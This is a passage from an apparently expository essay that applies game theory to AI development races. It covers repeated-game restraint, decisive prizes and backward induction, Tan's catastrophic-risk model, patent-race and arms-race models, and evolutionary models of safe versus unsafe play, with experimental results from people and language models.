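| Cooperation in the first round | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
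|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When theory allows cooperation, only about half of people, on average, start by cooperating. But in the seventh game, the rate ranged from 0% to 87% across the versions in which cooperation could be an equilibrium.

Much of that variation comes from a payoff that the trigger condition ignores, which is what a player gets by holding back while the other races. Call it *S*. The threshold for risk dominance is

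$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R+P-S}{T-S},$$

which is 3/5 = 0.6 in the two-developer table. Between 0.5 and 0.6, restraint is an equilibrium, but the risk of being the only one to hold back makes it a poor bet. At a factor of 0.52, a developer would need to be 86% sure that its rival was using a trigger strategy and not simply racing. At 0.665, being 34% sure is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games. High cooperation appears only when the conditions are very favourable.

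For the table's payoffs, their regression predicts that 57% of people would cooperate at the start of their fifteenth game if the factor is 0.665, and 40% if it is 0.475. The 40% figure is probably too high, because the regression does not account for the threshold between those two values of the factor.

The chance of another round increases cooperation much more once people have experience with the game, and this may be the hardest result to apply to AI. For one early experiment's payoffs, the survey estimates that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. AI developers and governments have experience of other rivalries, but they will presumably go through this race only once.

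When both players see the same noisy information about each other's actions, many still cooperate, and they become more forgiving. They often wait for a second or third bad signal before they punish, or return to cooperation after punishing. Results are mixed when the information is private. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder with only 16 participants, random shocks sometimes lowered the payoffs. The cooperation rate was 68% when players learned of the shocks afterwards and 21% when they did not. Aoyagi and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with 61% cooperating in the first round under private signals and 65% under perfect information.

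Changing partners harms cooperation more. Duffy and Ochs put people in groups of six or fourteen and matched them at random in every round. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium, because a single defection could spread distrust through the whole group, but people cooperated only about as much as in one-shot games. Similarly, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that repeated play helps language models cooperate, but much less when their partners vary. A few AI developers who meet the same rivals year after year are better placed to cooperate than the people or models whose partners changed.

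Talking can help players cooperate even when nobody can enforce what they say. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play against the language model GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. That chance is well above the game's trigger threshold of 0.35, yet without communication people cooperated in only 49% of rounds. One exchange of messages before each game raised this to 84%. The model nearly always opened by cooperating, so people had an unusually reliable partner. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the other player defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

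## Races that end with a decisive prize

The trigger strategies that sustain restraint require a later round in which to punish racing. Suppose A and B know they will play the two-developer game for exactly ten years. In year ten, neither can be punished later, so both race. In year nine, both know they will race in year ten regardless, so the threat of racing then deters neither, and they race in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Game theorists call this backward induction. It gives the same result for a hundred years, however patient the developers are.

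*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players race in every round, even in equilibria that rest on threats they would not carry out.

### A prize for racing alone

An AI race is more likely to end because somebody wins a decisive prize than because it reaches a date that everyone knows. A decisive prize is a reward for finishing first that is so large that it ends the competition. Suppose there are two developers and the discount factor is 0.8. A developer that races alone has a chance *q* each year of winning a prize worth 100, which ends the game. If both race, they block each other and nobody wins.

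Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. A developer that breaks the restraint gets 5 now and has a chance *q* of the prize. If it doesn't win, both developers race from next year on, which is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 today. Restraint therefore holds if

$$15\ \ge\ 5+100q+4(1-q),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q\ \le\ \frac{6}{96}\approx 6\%.$$

The limit falls to 0.6% with a prize of 1,000 and rises to 37.5% with a prize of 20. It depends much more on the size of the prize than on its finality. If the loser could go on punishing the winner, the limit for a prize of 100 would be 6% instead of 6.25%.

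Assuming that two racers block each other makes restraint easier to sustain. If they instead share the chance *q* equally, and the loser gets nothing afterwards, the limit drops to about 2.3%, because a developer that breaks the restraint can still win while its rival is punishing it.

Now suppose that the chance of winning alone is 2% a year at first but 10% from year ten on, because the decisive system is then within reach. Both developers know this. In year ten, racing alone is worth 18.6 and permanent restraint only 15, so both race. In year nine the chance is 2%, which is normally low enough for restraint to hold. But the developers will race from year ten whatever they do in year nine, so holding back is worth 3 + 4 = 7, while racing is worth 10.9. They therefore race in year nine and, by the same argument, in every earlier year.

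A game can unravel like this even if it has no last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the chance of another round starts high and falls slowly towards one half. Cooperation pays each player 2 a round, mutual defection pays 0, and defecting alone pays 5. Once the chance is near one half, endless cooperation is worth only about 4, less than the 5 from defecting alone, so cooperation must fail at some point. Because players expect this, they defect in every earlier round too. If defecting alone paid 4 instead of 5, cooperation could last.

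### What can stop the unraveling

Backward induction needs a date to start from. Suppose the developers don't know when the chance of winning will jump from 2% to 10%, but each year see a probability *h* that it will happen the next year. Holding back until the jump is then worth (3 + 4*h*)/(0.2 + 0.8*h*), and restraint survives as long as *h* is no higher than about 17%. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves more generally that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. (Doubt about a rival's type can also rescue it.)

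Restraint holds only while this uncertainty lasts. If developers can tell from their own test results that a decisive system is a year away, *h* rises towards 1 and restraint unravels.

A known ending also need not prevent restraint if the players can end the game in better and worse ways. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves a folk theorem for games of fixed length in which the one-shot game has several equilibria and each player prefers some of them to others. The players can then credibly reward restraint with a good ending and punish racing with a bad one.

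For example, suppose AI has become so dangerous in the last two years of the race that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 5. Each of those years is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint (3 each) is the good outcome and mutual racing (1 each) is the bad one. In the year before, a developer gains 2 by racing but is punished with a loss of 2 in each of the last two years, which has a discounted value of 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88. The loss exceeds the gain, so restraint holds in that year. It also holds in all earlier years, because the punishment would last even longer. If AI were this dangerous only in the last year, the loss would be 1.6 and restraint would fail.

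Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that it is enough to start with one player whose payoff at the end of the game can vary. The others can use that player's behaviour to reward or punish a second player, then use the second to influence a third. In Smith's three-player example without discounting, the second player's payoff can vary only in games of at least five rounds, and the third's only in games of at least nineteen. A player the chain never reaches gets its one-shot payoff, however long the game is. The two-developer table has only one equilibrium, so the chain cannot start.

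In the stag-hunt example, the danger makes mutual restraint an equilibrium in the final year, much as a large enough harm turned Abraham and colleagues' dilemma into a coordination game. A decisive prize makes restraint harder to sustain. If a lone racer has a 50% chance of winning 100 in the final year, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium in that year unless the danger also removes nearly all of the prize's expected value.

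Sharing can also make more than one ending possible. Benoît and Krishna imagine two partners who each pay a little into a joint account at the start of a long game. By the end the account has grown to 8, and the partners receive the money only if they agree on how to split it. An even split is an equilibrium, but so is giving everything to one partner, which means that a partner who cheated can end up with nothing. The threat of losing an even share of 4 outweighs the 3 that a partner gains by cheating in the last round. AI developers would need a much larger account if the last round offered a good chance of winning 100.

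A smaller prize makes restraint easier to sustain. If the winner had to give half of the prize of 100 to the public, restraint would hold for winning chances up to 13%.

Developers who can vary their speed may have another way to sustain some cooperation. Benoît and Krishna discuss work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which the chance of another round falls to zero. If players have a finite list of choices and the one-shot game has a single equilibrium, cooperation unravels completely. If choices are continuous, some cooperation can survive when the chance falls slowly enough, because the gain from cheating on a very small concession is also very small. This requires smooth payoffs, but payoffs jump when the entire prize goes to whoever is slightly ahead.

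### How people play when they know the last round

People do not race from the first round, at least not until they have had a lot of practice, even though backward induction predicts that they will. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In the new experiment, people played a four-round or eight-round prisoner's dilemma 20 or 30 times, with a randomly drawn partner each time. The payoffs made cooperation fairly attractive for some participants and less attractive for others.

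In the eight-round game with the milder payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while last-round cooperation became rare. Embrey and colleagues found that people gradually learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect for good. Among pairs that cooperated at the start, the most common round of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games they played. In the four-round game with harsh payoffs, first-round cooperation quickly fell to about 20%.

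In experiments by Embrey and colleagues, first-round cooperation depended on how much people could gain from cooperating compared with what they risked. The researchers were testing whether people cooperate because they cannot reason backwards through eight rounds. They chose payoffs that made a harsh eight-round game about as favourable to cooperation as a mild four-round one. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40% and 60%, although the longer game requires twice as many steps of reasoning.

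By the same measure, the two-developer table would be very favourable to a trigger strategy. Over eight years without discounting, this strategy does better than constant racing if a developer thinks there is at least an 8% chance that its rival is using it too.

In an AI race, however, this pattern would mean that developers hold back for most of the race and stop doing so near the end, when systems are most powerful. The experiments also had no prize, so people gained no more by defecting in the last round than in the first. A developer with a 50% chance of winning 100 in the last year would gain 52 by racing alone, compared with 2 in an ordinary year, so restraint would probably break down sooner than it did in the laboratory.

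### Tan's argument that a worse disaster does not deter

The models so far include the danger of racing in the yearly payoffs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) treats that danger separately and argues that making the disaster worse does not slow the race.

In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy AGI, at a cost *I*. It is safe with probability *π* and then creates a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. The leader's payoff *L* and the follower's payoff *F* are

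$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

A country prefers leading to following if *L* is greater than *F*. Both payoffs contain the expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

$$L-F=(1-2S)\pi V-I.$$

If *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *D* = 500, the leader expects −30 and the follower −100, so each country would rather lead. If the disaster is ten times as bad (*D* = 5,000), the leader expects −930 and the follower −1,000, but the advantage of leading is still 70.

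With these numbers, leading beats following whenever *V* is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 137.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Its upper end rises with *D*, the loss from a disaster, and reaches 1,262.5 when *D* is 5,000. The lower end does not depend on *D*, so Tan expects warning shots by themselves to change little.

The cost of the disaster cancels for any value of the follower's share, *S*, and a small share only makes leading more attractive. But the cancellation requires that the rival deploys if the first country doesn't. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates this. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. The cost of war therefore stays in the comparison, and a worse war deters more.

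Suppose, then, that a country which holds back expects its rival to deploy with probability *r*, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Deploying is now better only if

$$\pi V-I>(1-r)(1-\pi)D.$$

If the harm from a disaster is set at 500, a country deploys when it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to deploy. If the harm is set at 5,000, that threshold rises to 93%. A larger disaster therefore deters a country unless it is almost certain that its rival will deploy.

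Tan defends the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries decide whether to start a race. Backward induction could offer some support, because if both countries foresee that somebody will deploy by a certain date, each wants to deploy just before the other. But Tan doesn't derive the assumption from the countries' choices over time. The value of AGI changes continuously in his model, but the thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment, so on this point the model is closer to a one-shot game than it looks.

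The two countries must also suffer equal losses. If the leader would lose 500 and the follower only 400, the lowest value at which leading is attractive rises from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan leaves unequal losses to future work.

Finally, deployment must be equally safe whoever does it and whenever it happens. If a country thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 50 to it when a disaster costs 500, and an extra 500 when a disaster costs 5,000. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". In this case, a worse disaster speeds up the race. If both countries believe their own AGI would be safer, at least one of them is wrong.

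Tan assumes that safety improves with research, but compares leading and following at the same moment, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. It can affect the choice if waiting makes the rival's deployment safer. Suppose a country that waits expects its rival to deploy later, when AGI is 90% safe. If a disaster means a loss of 500, waiting yields −50 and leading −30, so the country still leads. If the loss is 5,000, waiting yields −500 and leading −930, so the country waits.

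### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. The first is a private penalty for unsafe deployment. In the example, a planner who counts both countries' losses would wait until *V* reached 262.5, and a penalty of 2*D*, or 1,000, makes the leader wait just as long. The leader's own loss no longer affects its decision, so the penalty must account for both countries' losses.

Nobody could collect a penalty after an existential disaster, so Tan wants developers to post the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. No company or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still raise the threshold. A developer might nevertheless accept losing the money in exchange for dominating the world.

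The second remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. In the example, giving the follower about 48% of the value would make the leader wait as long as the planner would. The required share approaches one half as *D* grows, so the split has to be almost equal when the disaster is very large. Such a promise is hard to believe, because a winner that dominates everybody else can refuse to pay. It would be more credible if rivals received their shares before anybody won, for example as part-ownership of the developer or control over its computers.

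Tan also considers verification. A country that sees that its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

### Whether the prize would be decisive

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. Sytsma's RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would last. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Imitation and investment tend to close these gaps. But using AI widely helps the leader improve it, and better AI spreads faster through the economy.

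When hardware is plentiful, these effects make the lead grow if

$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z,$$

where *β* measures how much wider use improves the technology, *ρ* how much better technology widens its use, and the two *λ*s how quickly the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both effects are 0.9 and both gaps close at 20% a year, the lead grows, since 0.81 is greater than 0.04. If the effects are 0.05 and 0.1 and the gaps close at 25% a year, it fades. A lead can also grow because better AI directly speeds up AI research. Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can become an advantage if the leader invests its extra income in more of it.

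The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Extending the initial head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often leads faded, but made hundredfold gaps more common.

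These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, but the chosen range already makes it self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of all runs. A more informative comparison is that about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

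The follower's chance of stopping the leader also depends on whether progress is self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. The strongest intervention prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

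Even with self-reinforcing progress, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop. At a discount factor of 0.8, a prize of 100 that arrives ten years after the breakthrough is worth about 11 today. Ignoring what the winner earns in the meantime, restraint would then hold for winning chances up to almost 90%. If the factor of 0.8 mostly reflects doubt about whether the race will continue, and winning removes that doubt, the delay reduces the prize's value much less.

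The income gap may also be a poor measure of what the loser gets. Sytsma models relative incomes, but a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could still be richer than it is today, so it might prefer a rival's safe victory to a dangerous race. But the model also assumes that AGI works reliably and leaves out military force, which a leader could use to make a much smaller advantage decisive.

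## Fixed plans and plans that respond to a rival's progress

A race model can cover many years and still give each player only one decision. This happens when each player sets a full schedule at the start, such as how much to spend each year, and keeps to it whatever its rival achieves. Game theorists call such a schedule an open-loop strategy. In an open-loop equilibrium, each schedule is a best reply to the others. Spending may vary from year to year, but the players have in effect chosen once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

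Players can instead follow rules that specify an action for every state, such as each combination of their own capability and their rival's. If the rules depend only on the current state, and no player could gain by departing from its rule in any state, they form a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each player then knows that its spending this year will change the state and therefore what its rival does next year.

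### A two-year investment game

Suppose developer A builds capability in year one and developer B in year two. The two compete for the same customers, so each unit earns less as the total grows. If A builds *x* units and B builds *y*, each unit earns its owner 12 − *x* − *y* after costs. B earns the most by building (12 − *x*)/2 units.

In the first case, both developers fix their plans at the start. A takes B's plan to build *y* units as given, so it does best by building (12 − *y*)/2. B chooses the same way, so each builds 4 units and earns 16.

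Now let B see what A has built before it decides. A knows that B will build 6 − *x*/2, so every extra unit of A's removes half a unit of B's. A therefore earns

$$x\left(12-x-\left(6-\frac{x}{2}\right)\right)=x\left(6-\frac{x}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at *x* = 6. B replies with 3. A earns 18 and B earns 9. If B were going to build 3 units anyway, A would build only 4.5. It builds the other 1.5 in year one to hold B back in year two.

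The fixed plans are no longer credible once B can see A's choice, because they require B to build 4 units whatever A does. If A builds 6, B earns 8 by building 4 but 9 by building 3.

### Patent races in which nobody can be ahead

Economists studied this distinction in models of patent races, where firms compete for an invention that only one of them can patent. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) sets out the early models. A firm's research spending determines its hazard rate, which here is the rate of discovery instead of disaster. Firms pay for research in one sum at the start in Loury's 1979 model, while in Lee and Wilde's 1980 model they pay continuously until one succeeds. In both models, each firm chooses its spending plan only once.

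With more rivals, each firm spends less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a hazard rate of *x* costs *x*²/2 a year. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm on its own then chooses a hazard rate of about 0.36, each of two rivals chooses 0.70, and each of five chooses 0.89. Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast between the models, because spending is a lump sum in Loury's and a yearly rate in Lee and Wilde's. A firm that spends more each year may still spend less in total if the race ends sooner.

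Vickers concludes that the two models are "not really models of races at all," because no firm can pull ahead in either. A firm that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday, so no firm has reason to care how long its rivals have been searching.

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) added time by letting firms vary their effort from moment to moment. Their strategies may also depend on how much each firm knows. But in equilibrium, effort depends only on the date, because past research still doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success. Firms would choose the same effort levels if they had to commit to a schedule at the start.

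In Reinganum's equilibrium, effort rises over time, as if the race were intensifying. Vickers attributed much of this rise to the assumption that research costs are discounted but the prize is not, which makes the prize steadily more attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted both and moved the final date far into the future, the solution became identical to Lee and Wilde's, in which each firm chooses a single rate of effort and never changes it.

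### Why a small lead can end a race

A lead matters once research builds experience that raises a firm's chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms that gain experience at the same speed. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both raced to the end, they would expect a loss.

If both firms stay in the race, the one that started first will be the first to reach the point at which continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. It will never quit after that, so the laggard will have to. The laggard can foresee this, so it quits at the start to save its money. Any head start leads to this result, even one so small that the laggard would have been almost as likely to win if both had stayed in.

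This result no longer holds if firms can commit to fixed plans. The laggard could then commit to doing research whatever happens, and the leader's best reply would be to drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore require subgame perfection, which rules out the laggard's empty threat.

A laggard stays in the race only if it has a chance of becoming the favourite, not just of winning. It could do so by getting lucky in an early stage of research and reaching the next stage first, or by catching up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues model unnoticed progress with firms that see only what their rivals did up to the previous period. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. The first firm to finish wins the prize. If both finish in the same period, the one with more total experience wins, and a coin toss decides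 if their experience is equal.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, and taking one step in a period costs 1 while taking two costs 3. If both firms are four steps from the end, they both take two steps per period, pay 6 each, and win half the time, so each expects a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4. If the leader is four steps from the end and its rival is six or more steps away, the rival quits. The leader then takes one step per period, pays 4 in total, and gains 16.

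When the firms are one step apart, neither firm's choice is predictable. If the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two, the laggard quits with 80% probability and otherwise tries to catch up, while the leader hurries with 70% probability. If the firms could observe each other with almost no delay, even this laggard would give up, and only tied firms would compete.

A larger prize prolongs the most wasteful phase, when tied firms are certain to run at full speed. In the example, this phase begins six steps from the end. If the prize doubles to 40, it begins twelve steps from the end.

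*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns moving towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage. The player further from the line can still deter its rival and win if it values the prize more, is more patient, or does research more efficiently.

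When progress depends partly on luck, the player who is behind no longer has to quit. In Harris and Vickers's later *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap shrinks. Vickers's thesis contains a related tug-of-war model, in which the winner is whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead. There, effort falls sharply once one player leads, though both keep trying until the end.

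Laboratory evidence for these predictions is mixed. In an experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), people invested most when they were tied, less when they led, and least when they were behind, and their play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session. But in an earlier experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. A leader may therefore be wrong to expect its rival to give up.

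### Arms races that shrink when rivals can watch

In patent races, a player that expects its rival to respond has a reason to invest more at the start. In arms races, expecting a response can have the opposite effect. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation*, compared fixed and responsive plans for two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumption. They found that countries that can monitor each other's weapon stocks end up with fewer weapons and are better off.

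A country's security in this model depends on the difference between its stock of weapons and its rival's, so an equal build-up makes neither safer. Under full cooperation, both would stop buying weapons and let the existing ones wear out. Without cooperation, each wants a certain lead over the other, which they cannot both have.

A country with a fixed plan weighs the cost of another weapon against the security it brings. A country with a responsive plan also considers that the weapon will make its rival less secure and lead the rival to buy more, which cancels part of the gain in security. Its incentive to buy is therefore weaker, as van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw explain in the 1987 working paper.

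The two-year game shows the same effect with different payoffs. Suppose A and B each want 10 more weapons than the other, and each loses the square of its distance from that goal plus the square of the number it builds. With fixed plans, each builds 10 and loses 200. If B can observe that A has built *x* weapons, B builds (*x* + 10)/2, so B adds one weapon for every two that A adds. A then builds only 6 and B builds 8, which reduces A's loss to 180 and B's to 128.

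The effect can be large in the full model. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, weapons wear out at 10% a year, and the benefit of a larger lead levels off one tenth as steeply as the cost of spending rises. Under the formulas, long-run stocks are then about half what they would be with fixed plans. But monitoring makes no difference if each weapon added to a country's lead is worth the same as the last, because the country then has no reason to react when its rival builds more.

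Spending records alone may not show whether countries are following fixed plans or responding to each other's progress. Even in the fixed-plan equilibrium, a country with fewer weapons than its rival spends more until the gap closes. An observer could mistake this for a reaction, but the country scheduled all the spending at the start. The two kinds of plan differ in what the country would do if its rival did something unexpected.

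### When responses reduce shared efforts

Building fewer weapons is an improvement because weapons harm the other side, but responsive plans can also reduce efforts that benefit everyone. In *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991), Fershtman and Nitzan studied people who contribute over time to something they all enjoy. If contributors adjust to the total they observe, they give even less than with fixed plans. Each contributor knows that the others will give less tomorrow if the total is larger today, and that they will partly make up for anyone who gives less.

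Suppose two developers, A and B, pay for safety research that both can use, and that 15 units would be enough. Each loses the square of the shortfall from 15 plus the square of its own contribution, and tries to minimize that loss. With fixed plans, each contributes 5. If A goes first and B can respond, A contributes 3 and B contributes 6, so the shortfall grows from 5 to 6. A's loss falls from 50 to 45, but B's rises from 50 to 72, which raises their combined loss from 100 to 117.

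| Two-year game | Fixed plans (A, B) | Responsive plans (A, B) | When A does more, B does | B's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing for customers | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | less | harms A |
| Arms | 10, 10 | 6, 8 | more | harms A |
| Shared safety research | 5, 5 | 3, 6 | less | helps A |

In all three games, A does more than it would under a fixed plan if its extra effort makes B react in a way that helps A, and less if B's reaction hurts A. A company competing for customers does more because its extra effort makes its rival retreat. A country builds fewer weapons because building more would lead the other side to do the same, and a developer contributes less to shared research because its partner would stop contributing if it did more. A developer would contribute more, however, if its work made its partner's more productive and so encouraged the partner to join in.

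The rule predicts only whether effort rises or falls. Whether the change is good depends on how effort affects everyone else, so less effort is an improvement in the arms game but a loss in the research game.

### What Markov strategies leave out

A Markov strategy depends only on the players' current positions, not on how they reached them. If A could have reached its current capability by either keeping or breaking a promise, B must respond the same way in both cases. In the repeated two-developer game there is no state to respond to, so the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to race every year. The Markov restriction rules out trigger strategies because they punish past conduct that no longer affects anyone's payoffs.

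Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend restricting attention to Markov strategies. Many dynamic games have a great many equilibria, and excluding strategies that depend on irrelevant history often leaves only a few. The restriction also lets researchers study how a state variable, such as the gap between two firms, affects behaviour. Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, and they avoid what Maskin and Tirole call bootstrapping, in which each player pays attention to a past event only because the others do. They also follow the principle that bygones are bygones, meaning that players should act the same way in two situations that offer the same choices and payoffs.

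The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to a similar assumption in models of bargaining. Suppose a player has demanded 60% in each of seventeen rounds, although its supposed strategy is to ask for 50%. The model requires the other player to keep expecting a demand of 50%, which leaves out the learning that a game over time should capture. Maskin and Tirole sympathize but answer that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure about each other's preferences. A Markov model can include this uncertainty, and the players then revise their beliefs as they watch each other.

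Stafford and Trager's objection is more serious for AI races. They accept that Markov models can show what affects players' incentives, but these models leave out self-enforcing agreements, which Stafford and Trager consider essential in past competitions. If a modeller allows only Markov strategies and finds that everyone races, the restriction may be the reason.

Markov players can still hold back when the current state makes restraint worthwhile. In Fearon (2011), *Arming and Arms Races*, countries choose in each period whether to build weapons and whether to attack. In some outcomes, two equal countries stop building at the first level of arms where a sudden build-up by one of them would no longer give it enough of an advantage. Cheating can also change the state, because racing while the other side holds back opens a gap in capability. A rival that races to close the gap hurts the cheater,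 even without intending to punish it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find Markov equilibria with mutual restraint.

Restraint is more robust in a Markov equilibrium than when it depends on punishing past violations, because rivals don't have to remember those violations, agree on what counted as one, or carry out a punishment that no longer benefits them.

### Safety spending in an AI race

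Suppose two AI developers divide their budgets between speed and safety. If they fix this split for the whole race, each weighs the safety it gives up against its better chance of winning, but doesn't expect its rival to react. A developer that later gets far ahead doesn't spend more on safety, and one that is level with its rival doesn't cut safety further.

When developers can adjust their budgets in response to a rival's progress, the patent-race models predict that safety spending will depend on the gap between them. A developer with a secure lead can slow down and test more carefully, much as the leader in Fudenberg and colleagues' example switches to single steps. Tied developers spend the least on safety. Developers would also cut safety spending at the beginning, when an early lead might still persuade a rival to give up. Such a lead is good for safety only if the laggard does give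 up. In Stafford and colleagues' model of risky technologies, a laggard that is close behind and hostile to the leader cuts corners instead.

If laggards speed up when they see a leader pull away, the arms model is the better guide. A developer that knows its sprint will cause a rival to sprint too has less to gain from it, so it can leave more of its budget for safety. Visible capabilities then improve safety, unlike in most cases of the 2013 model, where rivals cannot respond later.

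A developer may contribute less to safety research that every developer can use if it expects the others to fill the gap. Developers might therefore do best to let rivals see their capabilities but fix their contributions to shared research several years ahead. These commitments would have to be binding, since a developer that could revise its pledge would want to cut it as soon as the others had contributed.

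## Evolutionary race models and experiments with people and language models

The models so far assume that developers can work out their best strategy. Evolutionary game theory drops this assumption. It models a population of players who follow simple rules and copy those who earn more, to see which rules spread. Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this method to AI races in *To regulate or not* (2019), and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their model in 2020. In 2026, researchers reported how people and language models played a version of the same race.

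### When unsafe play spreads

Two teams race through *W* development steps towards a prize *B*. In each round, a team can play safe and advance one step, or play unsafe and advance *s* steps, where *s* > 1. Playing safe also costs *c* per round. Each round, the teams split earnings of *b* from products they release along the way, in proportion to their speed. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Others may also find out about its unsafe play in any round, in which case its products earn nothing that round.

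A team can always play safe, always play unsafe, or play tit-for-tat, where it starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues usually consider a population of 100 teams that race in pairs. Teams tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

Suppose the prize is near and large enough to dwarf the income from products. Two safe teams finish together after *W* rounds and split the prize, which gives each an average of *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe teams finish in *W*/*s* rounds, so each averages *s* times as much if it avoids a setback. Both teams are therefore better off safe if

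$$1>(1-p)s,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

But a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. In a large population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe team gets *B*/(2*W*) per round in half of its races and nothing in the others. An unsafe team wins alone in half of its races and ties in the others. Safe play earns more, and tends to take over, only if

$$\frac{1}{2}>(1-p)\left(s+\frac{s}{2}\right),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

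If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe play spreads. At a risk of 60%, for example, two unsafe teams earn 60% as much as two safe ones, but in the evenly split population unsafe teams earn 1.8 times as much as safe ones, so others copy them. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

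Han and colleagues call for regulation only between the two thresholds. They consider unsafe play beneficial when the risk is below 33%, but this depends on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe teams win the same prize as two safe ones, only sooner, which is a gain if they can go on to another race. If there is only one race and finishing early has no value in itself, safe play is better for both teams at any level of risk, and it spreads when the risk is above 67%.

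The model also counts only the teams' own earnings. In an extension, an unsafe team's disaster also wipes out its safe rival's earnings, but the thresholds for a near prize don't change, because a safe team that is losing the race has almost no earnings to lose. Counting harm to the public would lower the first threshold, since safety would be worth more to society. It wouldn't change the second, because teams would still copy whoever earned the most.

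### Why copying a rival fails when the prize is near

Tit-for-tat does well in ordinary repeated dilemmas, but it doesn't help when the prize is near. An unsafe team gains a small lead in the first round. A tit-for-tat team then copies it and matches its speed but never catches up, so the unsafe team wins the whole prize.

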